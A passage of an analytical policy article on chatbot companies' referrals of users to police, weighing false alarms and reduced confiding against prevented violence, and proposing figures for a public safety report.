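Monitoring also changes what pupils write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, about six in ten pupils agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because someone might be monitoring them online. Eight in ten said they were more careful about what they searched for. These are self-reports, and greater care is not always bad, since a pupil may have stopped looking up test answers. The survey asked about monitoring in general, so it can't show whether fewer false alarms would make pupils more open.

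It is unclear whether the alerts save lives. A 2023 study by the research institute RAND found little evidence of either benefits or harms. Schools have counted alerts much more carefully than they have tracked what happened to the children.

### The case for reporting more people

Supporters of wider reporting can point to the Florida man who described to a chatbot his plan to kill his former girlfriend. Without a referral, the police might never have heard of it. Many people who threaten violence will never act, but saving a life matters far more than an hour of a detective's time. The Tumbler Ridge families can reasonably ask why a company that judged a user too dangerous for its product didn't tell anyone else about that user.

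Police, however, can investigate only a limited number of referrals. If OpenAI wrongly reported one in 100,000 of its 900 million users each quarter, it would make 9,000 mistaken referrals, 45 times as many as all the referrals it makes now. Local officers would seldom see enough of these to develop alarm fatigue. The strain would fall on the central offices that sort them, such as the FBI, which handled both the Florida and the Brazilian cases. O'Leary promised Canada direct points of contact with its police, which should speed up urgent referrals but also concentrates the false alarms on a few people.

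OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse to the American clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, roughly 300 times its rate of referrals for violence. Software can recognise known abuse images by comparing them with a database, but it has no such test for whether an angry user means what they type.

People may also stop confiding in the chatbot. Suppose a strict standard leads to referrals for 40 of every 100 users who are planning violence, and a looser one would lead to 60 if they all kept confiding as before. The looser standard leads to more referrals if fewer than a third of these users stop telling the chatbot about their plans. Wider reporting is probably better on this narrow measure.

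The harm to everyone else could be larger. More than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's standard for police referrals concerns harm to others, but some of these people may not know that and may keep quiet out of fear. If 1% kept quiet, more than 13,000 a week would no longer get the chatbot's encouragement to seek help. Some might turn to a friend instead, which could be better for them.

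The closest evidence on how reporting affects confiding comes from laws governing therapists. Many American states require therapists to warn people whom a patient has threatened. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared states as these laws came into force and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5%. Dangerous patients may have avoided treatment or hidden their thoughts, or therapists may have declined to see them. More reporting may therefore not reduce violence. This finding applies only loosely to chatbots, because a therapist can treat a violent patient, while a chatbot may do little good or even make things worse.

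There is a good case for reporting a believable plan for mass killing even when the user has given no date, because *B* is so large, but a much weaker case for reporting violent talk in general. For lesser dangers, a direct question from the chatbot or a message to someone the user has chosen would do less harm if the company is wrong. A company that loosens its standard should do so for one kind of danger at a time and find out how the police respond before extending the change.

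### What a useful public report would contain

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that will cover the second half of 2026, with updates every six months, but it has not committed to particular figures. It should report referrals in a similar way to government requests, for which it already publishes both the total and how many led it to disclose data. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of users' conversations and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

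| Figure | What it would help readers judge |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged, reviewed, investigated and referred, by type of danger | Where most cases drop out |
| Referrals that police found credible, found baseless or never reported back on | Precision |
| Outside experts' ratings of a random sample of cases that staff did not refer | Whether the standard misses serious cases |
| Known attacks by users whose accounts staff had already reviewed | The minimum number of misses |
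| Time from the user's message to the referral | Whether warnings arrive in time |
| Alerts to parents and trusted contacts, and how many recipients found them justified | Precision outside police cases |
| Each change to the referral standard, with its date | Whether a rise in referrals reflects more danger or a new rule |

None of these figures would reveal a classifier's threshold to an attacker. Figures for small countries could be combined so that nobody can identify the person behind a single referral. The experts' ratings would be opinions, since nobody knows what an unreported user would have done, but if the experts often disagreed with the staff, that would be a good reason to re-examine the standard.

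Data on police outcomes will be incomplete. If police found 60 of 200 referrals credible and 90 baseless, and didn't report back on the other 50, precision could be anywhere from 30% to 55%. Publishing that range would be far more informative than publishing only the number of referrals. To narrow it, OpenAI would need police forces to agree to report results, and it could sensibly start with the direct contacts it promised Canada.
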